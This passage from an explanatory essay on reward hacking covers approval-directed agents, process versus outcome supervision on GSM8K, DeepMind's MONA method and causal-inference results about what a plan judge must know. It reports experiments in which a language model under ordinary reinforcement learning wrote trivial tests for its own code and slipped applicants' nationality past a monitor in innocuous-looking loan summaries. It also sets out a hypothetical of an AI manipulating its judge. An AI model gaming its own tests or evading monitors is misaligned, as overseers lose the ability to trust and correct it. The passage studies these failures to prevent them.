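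An action then has to look good to both, so Arthur's decisions can be only as good as the weaker of the two. Christiano hopes to raise that limit by giving Hugh more time, assistants and computing power, and by letting him rate many small decisions. Christiano also expects errors to do less damage than they would in an agent with its own goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes lackadaisical but does not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

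The size of the ratings matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for staying put and −1,000 for a collapse, driving has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur stays. A judge who only passes or fails plans can encourage reckless plans in the same way.

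Arthur might also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because Hugh misunderstands them. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal decisions depend on Hugh's approval as well. Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, so Arthur would not do one. This comes close to scoring reasons, but it depends on how Arthur actually makes decisions, and a plan Arthur submits may not show that.

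### Correct steps in school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. Their 70-billion-parameter language model wrote out its reasoning line by line before giving a final answer.

In the most outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and produced 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. In the simplest process-based version, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written. They also trained a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions, on human judgments of individual steps. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's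 attempt, and marked the first major mistake. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 attempts. The researchers trained another reward model only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer.

The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, which checking only the answer would miss. In one example, which they chose because it was bad, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly concludes that he uses 12 masks in two days, but one of its steps says he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

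| Training | How the model's answer was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
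| Human-written solutions, then rewards for steps | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the 3.8% rate for what they call their best process-based method and the 12.4% rate they give as the best result from training directly on final answers. But the two methods differ in more than their rewards, because the model with the 12.4% rate never learned from the human-written solutions, apart from the five examples in its prompt. When the researchers started from a model that had learned from them and then rewarded only final answers, the rate was 3.7%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating good solutions and choosing carefully among attempts, and the table doesn't show that rewarding steps adds anything more.

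The error rates are also imprecise. Annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The 3.8% rate would likewise range from 0.5% to 7.1%.

The predictions of the reward model trained only on final answers unexpectedly matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this model to reward the version that started from five examples, that version's rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

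They warn against generalizing from mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so scoring the steps and scoring the answer reward nearly the same behaviour. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, a tutor that hands out an answer key can raise students' scores without making any error that a checker of steps would find.

### The price of deterrence

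When a bad step does improve the result, the score for steps must outweigh the reward for results to discourage it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning with added step scores favours a process that both looks good and gets a high result. An agent can satisfy both demands with a bad plan if the judge doesn't recognize it as bad.

The earlier threshold for deterring the tutor, a penalty λ above 1.9, assumed a judge who always recognizes the answer key. If the judge catches the key only with probability p, the tutor expects 2.9 − pλ from using it, against 1 from practice, and prefers practice only if

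pλ > 1.9

The penalty must exceed 3.8 if the judge catches half of all cases, 19 if it catches one in ten, and 190 if it catches one in a hundred.

Very large penalties cause trouble when the judge sometimes condemns honest practice too. If that happens with probability q, practice is worth 1 − qλ, and it beats the answer key only if (p − q)λ > 1.9. Practice must also be worth more than the 0 points the tutor gets for doing nothing, which requires qλ < 1. A penalty can meet both conditions only if p is more than 2.9 times q. If the judge catches one key in ten and condemns one honest plan in twenty, any penalty large enough to deter cheating also makes doing nothing better than teaching.

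The formula also treats p as fixed, although training may lower it. Versions of the cheating plan that the judge misses earn more reward than versions it catches, so training reinforces the missed ones. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

### MONA removes the later reward

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that does not rely on deterrence. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

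Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows. In state sᵢ, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops everything inside the brackets and puts the judge's approval A in its place:

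r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Approval here is the judge's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted because each action gets credit only for its own step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only when the judge can see why their early steps are useful.

Suppose the tutor chooses a plan at the start of term, which immediately reduces its reward, and gets the test score at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the answer key with the 3 points it later brings in, but under MONA those points don't count toward the choice of plan. A judge who sees no educational use in the key gives it an approval of 0, so its total is −0.1, while practice gets −2 plus an approval of 3, for a total of 1. The tutor therefore chooses practice, although the judge has imposed no penalty and may not have realized that the key was a way to cheat.

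This works only if the judge gives approval without looking at what happened. If the judge waits for the test results and approves of whatever raised them, the answer key gets its 3 points back. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on an action's observed consequences, and describe a range of other ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe. The judge could approve only of actions that would help the judge finish the task personally. A less restrictive judge forecasts how useful an action will be when the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. They modelled this second kind of approval in their main experiments.

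A better predictor, such as a prediction market, brings more knowledge to the forecast but also more risk. Traders might notice a hidden trick, correctly predict that it will earn a high reward, and bid up the action without explaining why. At the extreme, the judge lets the agent finish the task and uses the final reward as approval, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

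An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in a causal diagram with a single decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues place the same condition on what an agent can intend.

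In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the state it immediately produces, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward. All those rewards count toward the agent's utility, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from the action onward. A MONA agent has a control incentive over only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, because no path leads from later states or rewards to anything it is optimizing when it chooses the action.

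The theorem also shows why approval must not depend on results. If the judge looked at a later state before giving approval, the diagram would gain an arrow from that state to the approval. A path from the action to its utility would then run through the later state, and the incentive would return.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the judge at the moment of approval, for example by making a poor action look promising. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, discussed an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo based on this incentive. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the judge reads its first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. If the judge imagines a bestseller and doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, the judge will approve the first step of a long manipulative plan. Lindner generally thinks that such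 a plan must look at least as good to the judge as an honest one to earn a reward under MONA, and that the early steps of a hack usually look strange. If so, bad plans are less likely to be rewarded, but this depends on the judge noticing the strangeness.

### Tests that the agent wrote for itself

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. In their Test-driven Development experiment, the model received a Python programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Its reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. The setup imitates situations where people rely on an AI system to help evaluate its own work.

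A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests. The researchers instructed it to check whether each input was valid and each expected output correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The grade counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code, and long code incurred a small deduction. The researchers told the model being trained to act as a "bad programmer", since it could already solve such problems and training would otherwise have had little to improve. They trained on 649 problems, with ten random seeds for each method, and evaluated on 500.

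After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning was writing one trivial test ten times, along with code that passed it and solved little else. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned high measured reward but did badly on the researchers' held-out tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on those tests, and its code for the sorting problem did sort the list. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both models tried multi-step hacks during training, so a lack of exposure to the hacks does not explain why the MONA model avoided them.

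The repeated test was correct, so a grader who checked only correctness would have had no reason to mark it down. Ordinary reinforcement learning encouraged it because easy tests made the later reward easier to earn. MONA stopped that later reward from reinforcing the choice of tests.

But removing the benefit of easy tests doesn't explain why a model would write good ones. Filan raised this point in the interview, noting that a short, easy test is among the simplest things to write. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions didn't ask for them, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA model avoided trivial tests. His team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The higher scores for thorough tests may therefore have contributed to MONA's success in this experiment, although they were not enough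 to stop the hack under ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Loan decisions without nationality

The other language-model experiment, Loan Application, used a rule about method. The model read an invented loan application and summarized the facts that mattered for the decision. It then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The model earned 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 point otherwise.

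The researchers built the data so that breaking the rule would raise a model's score. They labelled applications "accept" when income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Nationality therefore predicted every label, while comparing income with expenses predicted only 70% of them. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

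Across five random seeds for each method, the MONA model scored close to 0.4, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that. Both incurred penalties of less than 0.002 out of a possible 1. The second model was putting information about nationality into its summaries in a form the monitor missed.

To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA model did about as well as before. Because this test is an intervention, it gives much stronger evidence of how the model makes decisions than the clean-looking summaries do.

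Because the monitor failed, the penalty was also too small to deter the model. A model that used nationality perfectly would gain up to 0.6 points per decision over an honest one, while the average penalty was below 0.002. The researchers would have had to multiply the penalty by more than 300 to cancel that gain, even if the model never got better at avoiding the monitor.

Further evidence came from a run in which the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for discussing nationality. The results hardly changed. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out of the explicit text and still passed the information on. Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality before training.

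In both experiments, the two methods used the same scores at each step and differed only in whether the reward from the later step counted toward the earlier one, so the difference in behaviour came from that change. The monitor's score can't explain MONA's success in the loan task, since reversing it made almost no difference. Neither experiment scored the model's reasons. The grader had instructions to check whether tests were correct, and the monitor checked for a forbidden topic. These results support changing which rewards an action gets credit for, but they are weak evidence for adding an intent term to an otherwise ordinary score.

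The loan task also differs from causal Goodhart because the model was predicting a label that was already fixed, not trying to change whether an applicant deserved a loan. A correlate works well for that purpose. The model's mistake was its method, so the experiment tests whether training can keep an agent to a permitted method, but not whether it can lead an agent to act on causes.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a version of MONA that based approval on results. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. The optimization was still short-sighted, but the hack returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality without any explicit mention of it, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. The agent could learn how the fixed model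 would react, so it did not need to cooperate with its later self.

### Single-step hacks and surprising plans

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only a single action. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. Lindner said this sometimes happened and that the deduction for long code was meant to prevent it. MONA also doesn't prevent sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because one flattering answer can earn a high rating immediately. If the tutor could hand over the answer key and collect the test score in the same step, the key would again be worth 2.9.

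The designer therefore has to decide how much activity counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest unit that the judge can evaluate accurately. Lindner argues that an agent has fewer ways to deceive a judge in one step than in ten, and less chance to lead the task into situations the judge doesn't understand. But a single long or powerful step can also be hard to evaluate, and an agent with superhuman abilities might need very short steps.

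MONA also does not guarantee good behaviour across several steps. An agent might start a hack by accident because its first move happens to look useful, or it might have learned a tendency to hack in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that training has optimised for.

The other drawback is weaker performance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder. A human judge would have given the move little approval, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn it. An agent that can learn only what its judge finds promising will miss good strategies the judge doesn't foresee, as well as bad ones.

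How much performance MONA loses depends on the forecasts of future value used for approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals each action's true future value under optimal play. If approval instead equals the value of letting an expert continue from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. Both results assume perfect forecasts and perfect optimization.

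*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied forecasts that a program learned from examples, in a small grid world where the agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may have had too little training. An agent that rarely does anything useful also gives little evidence about whether it would have cheated.

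Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer check reliably. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

In the tutor example, MONA replaces one kind of causal Goodhart failure with another. It removes the tutor's incentive to use the answer key, but a judge who relies on past data will overrate neat homework, as the mistaken tutor did, and favor tidying homework over practice. The tutor then tidies the homework, and the disappointing test results don't change its plan unless the judge learns from them and changes the forecast.

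## Whether a judge needs a causal model of the task

A judge who overrates neat homework may have read the past data perfectly. Neatness and understanding do go together, and the regression slope of 2/3 between them is correct. What the judge doesn't know is which of the two causes the other. The argument that a judge needs such knowledge runs as follows, where "past data" means observations from a time when nobody was intervening:

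1. To prevent causal Goodhart, a judge must rate a plan by what would happen to the goal if the agent carried the plan out.
2. Two worlds can produce identical past data and still differ in what the plan would do to the goal.
3. A judge who knows only the past data must treat the plan the same way in both worlds.
4. Such a judge therefore gets at least one world wrong, and avoiding the error takes causal knowledge from some other source.

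### Two worlds with the same data

Let X and Y be normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. In one world X causes Y, and in the other Y causes X:

Y = 0.5X + e

X = 0.5Y + u

Here e and u are independent noise with variance 0.75. In both worlds each variable has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, so no one could distinguish the worlds even with unlimited observations.

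Suppose the designer wants Y to rise, and an agent proposes raising X by 2, which subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. If X causes Y, the plan raises Y by 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If Y causes X, the plan leaves Y unchanged, for a net loss of 0.5. A judge who knows only the joint distribution of X and Y can't tell which case holds, so the judge approves the plan with the same probability a in both. Compared with the right verdict, the expected loss is 0.5(1 − a) if X causes Y and 0.5a if Y causes X. These add up to 0.5, so the judge loses at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

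The tutor's world has a twin of this kind. In the tutor's equations, practice causes understanding and understanding causes neatness. In the twin, neat work produces understanding, and students who understand the subject practise more. With suitable noise, the twin reproduces every variance and correlation among the three variables, but the plans have very different values:

| World | Practice raised by 3: gain in understanding minus cost | Neatness raised by 3: gain in understanding minus cost |
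|---|---|---|
| Practice → understanding → neatness | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Neatness → understanding → practice | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

Past data are sometimes more helpful than this. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that the joint distribution of two variables doesn't determine which one causes the other unless the process that generates the data satisfies additional assumptions. A judge who makes such an assumption, for instance about the form of the equations, can sometimes work out the direction. But the assumption is itself causal knowledge, and the judge has to get it from somewhere other than the joint distribution.

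### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) proved a theorem about incentives based on this ambiguity in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Strategic classification is the study of people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. In the paper's main example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, and applicants respond by contributing more. This makes them more skilled if contributing makes people better engineers, but it only improves their ratings if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute.

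In the formal version, an applicant with features x chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the company's rating rule and c is the cost of the change. A causal model then gives the effect on her skill, Y. The comparison is counterfactual, because she chose the change in light of the features she already had. It asks what this person's skill would have been if she had changed her features, given what they were before. The improvement from a rule f is the average over everyone:

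I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement. Otherwise it incentivizes gaming.

This definition does not depend on motives. A tutor that tidies homework because it sincerely believes neatness produces understanding is gaming, even though it passes the guarantee test for intending understanding. A judge who applied Miller and colleagues' distinction would therefore catch the mistaken plans that an intention-based term misses, but would need to know what each plan actually does.

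Intuition is an unreliable guide to cause and effect. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't raise productivity, although some employers do it in that hope and the idea sounds plausible.

### Orienting a causal graph by designing incentives

The theorem concerns what Miller and colleagues call the good incentives problem. The designer receives the joint distribution of the features and the goal, and the costs of changing each feature. The designer must then find a rule that produces improvement, or correctly report that none exists.

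Suppose a procedure always solved this problem. We could then use it on a causal graph in which we know which variables are directly linked but not which way the arrows point. To orient the link between A and B, we make B the goal and specify that people can change A freely but would lose more by changing anything else than any rating could give them. If A causes B, some change to A raises B on average, and rewarding exactly that change produces improvement, so the procedure must return a rule. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, so the procedure must report failure. Repeating this for each link orients the whole graph.

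The proof assumes that the graph has no cycles, the noise terms are independent of one another, and the variables stay within known bounds. Most importantly, it assumes that for every cause, some change to it raises the effect on average. This last assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise. It fails, for example, if Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages 0. X then affects how widely Y varies, but no change to X raises Y's average, so the procedure would report failure even though X is a cause of Y.

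The theorem is also about a procedure that works for any goal and any costs. A company could find one good hiring rule by luck, without solving causal discovery. Miller and colleagues say their results are not "hardness results per se". Designing incentives is subject to the usual limits on inferring causes from data and adds no new ones.

A companion result is closer to plan scoring. Several earlier papers assumed that an action costs nothing if it doesn't raise the goal, and otherwise costs more the more it raises it. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function also orients the causal graph. In a linear example, it is enough to know the cost of raising each feature by one unit and the cost of lowering it by one unit. A feature is a cause of the goal exactly when one of these changes has a positive cost, and that change is the one that raises the goal.

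### From incentives to judges of plans

Miller and colleagues do not discuss judges who read an agent's plan, so applying their argument to such judges is an inference. It is a small step, because a cost function of the kind just described ranks actions by their true effect on the goal, as an ideal judge of plans would.

Suppose a judge always flags a plan that acts on a non-cause and never flags one that acts on a cause. The judge's verdict on the plan "raise understanding by increasing practice and nothing else" shows the direction of the link between practice and understanding. The same plan with neatness in place of practice tests the link between neatness and understanding. If the judge passes the practice plan and flags the neatness plan, the verdicts rule out the twin world. Repeating this for every link recovers the causal graph, so the judge's verdicts contain all the information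 in it.

The judge has to be right about good plans as well as bad ones, because someone who condemns every plan catches all the bad ones without knowing anything about teaching. The theorem's exception also applies to a judge who flags plans for failing to raise the goal, without asking whether they act on a cause. When Y = εX, that judge would correctly flag a plan to change X, and we would wrongly infer that X is not a cause of Y.

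Much of the work on incentives for improvement assumes the causal knowledge it needs. Miller and colleagues point out that two well-known models assume the evaluator knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) sort features in advance into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which do not. Their goal is to predict accurately after people respond, so they don't require the outcome to improve.

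Their analysis shows why it matters whether features are causal or correlative. If a rule uses only correlative features, people change those features without changing their outcomes, so the old relationship between feature and outcome no longer holds. If it uses only causal features, and these are independent of any unobserved causes, people's responses change how common each feature value is but not its relationship with the outcome. A judge who could tell the two kinds of feature apart would already know which plans to flag.

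### What robust agents must know

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision from partial observations after someone has changed its environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value. The agent knows what changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between its result and the best possible one. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret across a large enough set of such changes, an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from its decisions. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero. They also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

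An example adapted from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows how the reconstruction works. An agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and earns a point if it is right. When someone sets X to 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number can ask the agent what it would guess under a lottery that sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y directly to 1. The chance that Y is 0 is then 0.7q, so the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when q passes 5/7. From that switch, the observer calculates 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. A similar lottery with X set to 1 shows that Y is then 0 with probability 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so X must affect Y.

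Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to relearn the job, so they must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A judge of plans is in a similar position. Suppose the judge reads what the tutor intends to change and predicts whether a student's understanding will be above a pass mark. The plan corresponds to the change to the environment, and the prediction is the judge's decision. If the judge predicts nearly as well as possible for every such plan, including plans that choose at random between several changes, the theorem implies that the predictions contain an approximate causal model of everything that influences understanding. Richens and Everitt don't apply their result to judges, so this too is an inference.

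The theorem applies only to agents that perform well across interventions on every variable in the environment. It excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. When regret is above zero, weak causal links may be impossible to recover. The original proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, so it suits a judge that only predicts, but not a tutor that acts on its students. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this restriction and extended the result to tasks with a sequence of decisions.

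In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that can reach many goals in a fixed environment, where a world model consists of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. But they prove that nothing informative about these probabilities can be recovered from the behaviour of a short-sighted agent, one that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step. A MONA agent is a somewhat different case because it pursues approval, but it relies on the judge for foresight, so the judge is the one who has to know what causes understanding, if anyone does.

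### How much knowledge is enough

None of these results requires the judge to draw a causal diagram. Miller and colleagues say that anyone who provides incentives for improvement must have "some, possibly implicit, knowledge" of the causes. An experienced teacher may know, without ever having put it in causal terms, that practice works and tidying does not.

Richens and colleagues show how much an agent's behaviour can encode without any explicit model. Their method offers an agent a choice between two incompatible sequences of sub-goals and notes which one it pursues, since the choice indicates which sequence is more likely to succeed. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, the error in estimating a transition probability P is at most

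√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an optimal agent and a 50% chance, this limit falls to 0.1 with sequences of 51 sub-goals and to 0.01 with sequences of 5,001. An agent that often fails can still encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

The judge's knowledge can also be incomplete. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, by Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), considers agents that must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. If the same situation calls for different actions in two environments, an agent that does well in both must have different memory contents in each. It may not need to tell them apart if the same action is good enough in both.

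With the plan to raise X by 2, for example, a judge can keep the expected loss to 0.1 or less in each world only by approving the plan at least 80% of the time in the world where it works and at most 20% of the time in the other. The distributions of the judge's possible memories in the two worlds can therefore overlap by at most 40%. But if two worlds differ only in whether understanding affects neatness, the correct verdict on every plan to raise understanding is the same in both, so the judge need not distinguish them. Recovering the full local dynamics from memory requires more, and Yamin and colleagues' proof covers only a memory that can also predict the value of actions for a rich set of test goals.

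The judge doesn't need to be certain, either. Suppose a judge gives probability w to the tutor's true world and 1 − w to its twin. The expected value is then 3w − 2 for practice and 2(1 − w) − 0.5 for neat homework, so practice has the higher expected value when w exceeds 0.7. *Causality in the human niche*, a 2025 paper on what machine learning can take from human cognition, observes that people often use incomplete and approximate causal models, which can still guide action well.

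This reply refutes the claim that every judge needs a complete causal graph, since a few facts about teaching are enough to judge three familiar plans. However, the agent chooses which plans to submit, and training rewards any plan that the judge overrates. An agent that explores widely will therefore tend to find plans that the judge doesn't know enough to score correctly. As the plans become more varied, the judge's task becomes more like the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem, where partial knowledge is not enough.

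### When rewarding a correlate works

A judge cannot safely condemn every scheme that rewards a non-cause, as a counterexample from Miller and colleagues shows. In it, X causes Y and Y causes Z, each with added noise of variance 1. These equations match the tutor's world, where X is practice, Y is understanding and Z is neatness. The rating depends only on Z, and people can change both X and Z directly.

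The cost of changing X by a₁ and Z by a₂ is

½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²)

where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The number C₁₂ says how the two changes interact. If it is negative, doing both together costs less than the sum of doing each alone. The best response to the rating is to change X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁, so Y improves by −C₁₂.

Suppose C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5. A student who is rewarded for neatness raises practice by 0.5 and neatness by 1, and understanding rises by 0.5. These changes take 0.5 units of effort in total, compared with 0.625 for raising neatness by the same amount without extra practice. Practice could reduce the effort in this way if it makes it easier for students to write out their answers cleanly. If the changes don't interact, so that C₁₂ = 0, the student only tidies, and understanding stays the same. If C₁₂ = 0.5, tidying makes practice harder, so the student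 practises less and understanding falls by 0.5.

A judge who flags every scheme based on a correlate will reject some that work. "The tutor tidies the homework" and "the tutor rewards students for tidy homework" both aim at neatness, but the second plan might lead students to practise. To tell the helpful plan from the harmful one, the judge still has to know that practice causes understanding and whether neatness makes practice easier or harder. The designer can use a non-causal metric, but then has to know more about how people respond to it.

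### Checking the agent's own causal account

A judge who doesn't know the subject could ask the agent to explain why its plan should work, as the causal-transparency comment suggested. An honest explanation would expose the answer key. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to argue for its action before the judge gives approval, though they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

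Checking whether the account is true is harder. The judge can compare it with past data and sometimes refute it. Suppose the tutor claims that practice and neatness are separate, unrelated causes of understanding. Then the two should be uncorrelated, but in the past data they correlate at about 0.58, so the account is wrong. Suppose instead the tutor describes the twin world, in which neatness causes understanding and understanding leads to practice. This account fits every correlation exactly. It would justify tidying the homework, and a judge with only the past data has no grounds to reject it.

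Richens and Everitt suggest a more promising version, which is to extract a causal model from the agent's behaviour. Formal definitions of intention need a causal model, and some critics doubt that these definitions are practical because such models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned one, which others can extract. For a score-seeking tutor, that model would include the causal path from the answer key to the score.

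This depends on having evidence that the agent can be trusted. The proof covers agents that perform well across many changes to their environment, and a tutor that has only seen past data has not shown that it can. The judge would have to run experiments that test the tutor under interventions and measure how well it does.

### Learning from experiments

A single experiment distinguishes the two worlds with correlation 0.5. The experimenter sets X to 2 for one group and to 0 for another, then compares the average of Y. The difference should be 1 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. With 32 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.25, so the two predictions are at least four standard errors apart. *Causality in the human niche* argues more generally that acting on the world greatly simplifies causal learning, and that people do this all the time.

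Researchers have used the same idea in strategic classification. According to Horowitz and Rosenfeld, Bechavod and colleagues learn causes through indirect experiments as people respond online, while Harris and colleagues treat published decision rules as instruments. An instrument pushes people to change their behaviour but affects the outcome only through that behaviour. If a company changes its hiring rule for unrelated reasons, and applicants contribute more open-source code as a result, any later change in their skill is evidence about the effect of contributing. Both approaches apply only to regression, where the rule predicts a number. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's own method retrains over several rounds and can encourage people to change in ways that provide information about cases with little data.

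The judge's records must separate what happened naturally from what the agent caused. Ashton thinks the barometer-pressing algorithm failed because its memory mixed natural high readings with forced ones. A judge who records tidied homework together with homework that was already neat would learn from a similar mixture.

A more serious difficulty appeared in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, where the hack returned once approval was based on outcomes. A judge learns about causes from results, but a judge who rewards the agent according to the agent's own results is rewarding outcomes again, only more slowly.

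A designer can keep most of the benefit by giving the judge causal evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own actions. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval can draw on high-effort sources, including whole research projects, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome of the agent's actions in the world. Before training the tutor, the designer could ask teachers to tidy the homework of a random half of another class and then give both halves an exam. The judge would learn that tidying doesn't help, and the tutor would have had no influence over the finding.

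The trial has to measure understanding. If the teachers tried out the answer key and looked only at test scores, they would find that it causes a 3-point increase and conclude that it works. They would need a measure that the key can't help with, such as a long oral exam. That may be far too expensive to give every student every week, which is why the designer was using a test score, but a small trial needs it only once. Even with a good measure, the judge learns only about the plans someone thought to try, and an inventive agent will propose others.

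### How a plan judge can introduce the error

A judge without causal knowledge can miss a mistake or, worse, cause one that training on results would have corrected.

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examines an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, in problems where an action is evidence of something it can't affect. The overseer might estimate an action's value by conditioning on it, as with an observation, or by treating it as an intervention. The agent may weigh actions differently from the overseer. Oesterheld shows that the agent's reasoning determines its behaviour if the overseer scores what actually happened, but the overseer's reasoning determines it if the overseer sees only the action.

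The regression judge makes a slightly different error, using data on untouched homework to forecast the effect of tidying, but its reasoning controls behaviour in the same way. A judge who sees only the plan gives neat homework 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and practice 3 − 2 = 1, so a tutor that seeks approval tidies the homework even if it knows that tidying is useless. Rewards from actual test scores would give neatness −0.5 and practice 1. With the answer key locked away, a tutor training on scores alone would soon drop the tidying and assign practice, so in that case the judge is the only source of causal Goodhart.

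Keeping the actual score alongside the judge's rating limits the damage. Let J be the judge's forecast of the gain in understanding minus the cost of the plan, and suppose the judge correctly sees that the answer key teaches nothing. The tutor's total is then its actual score minus cost, plus λJ:

| Plan | Actual score minus cost | Regression judge's J | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 2 | Total if λ = 4 |
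|---|---|---|---|---|---|
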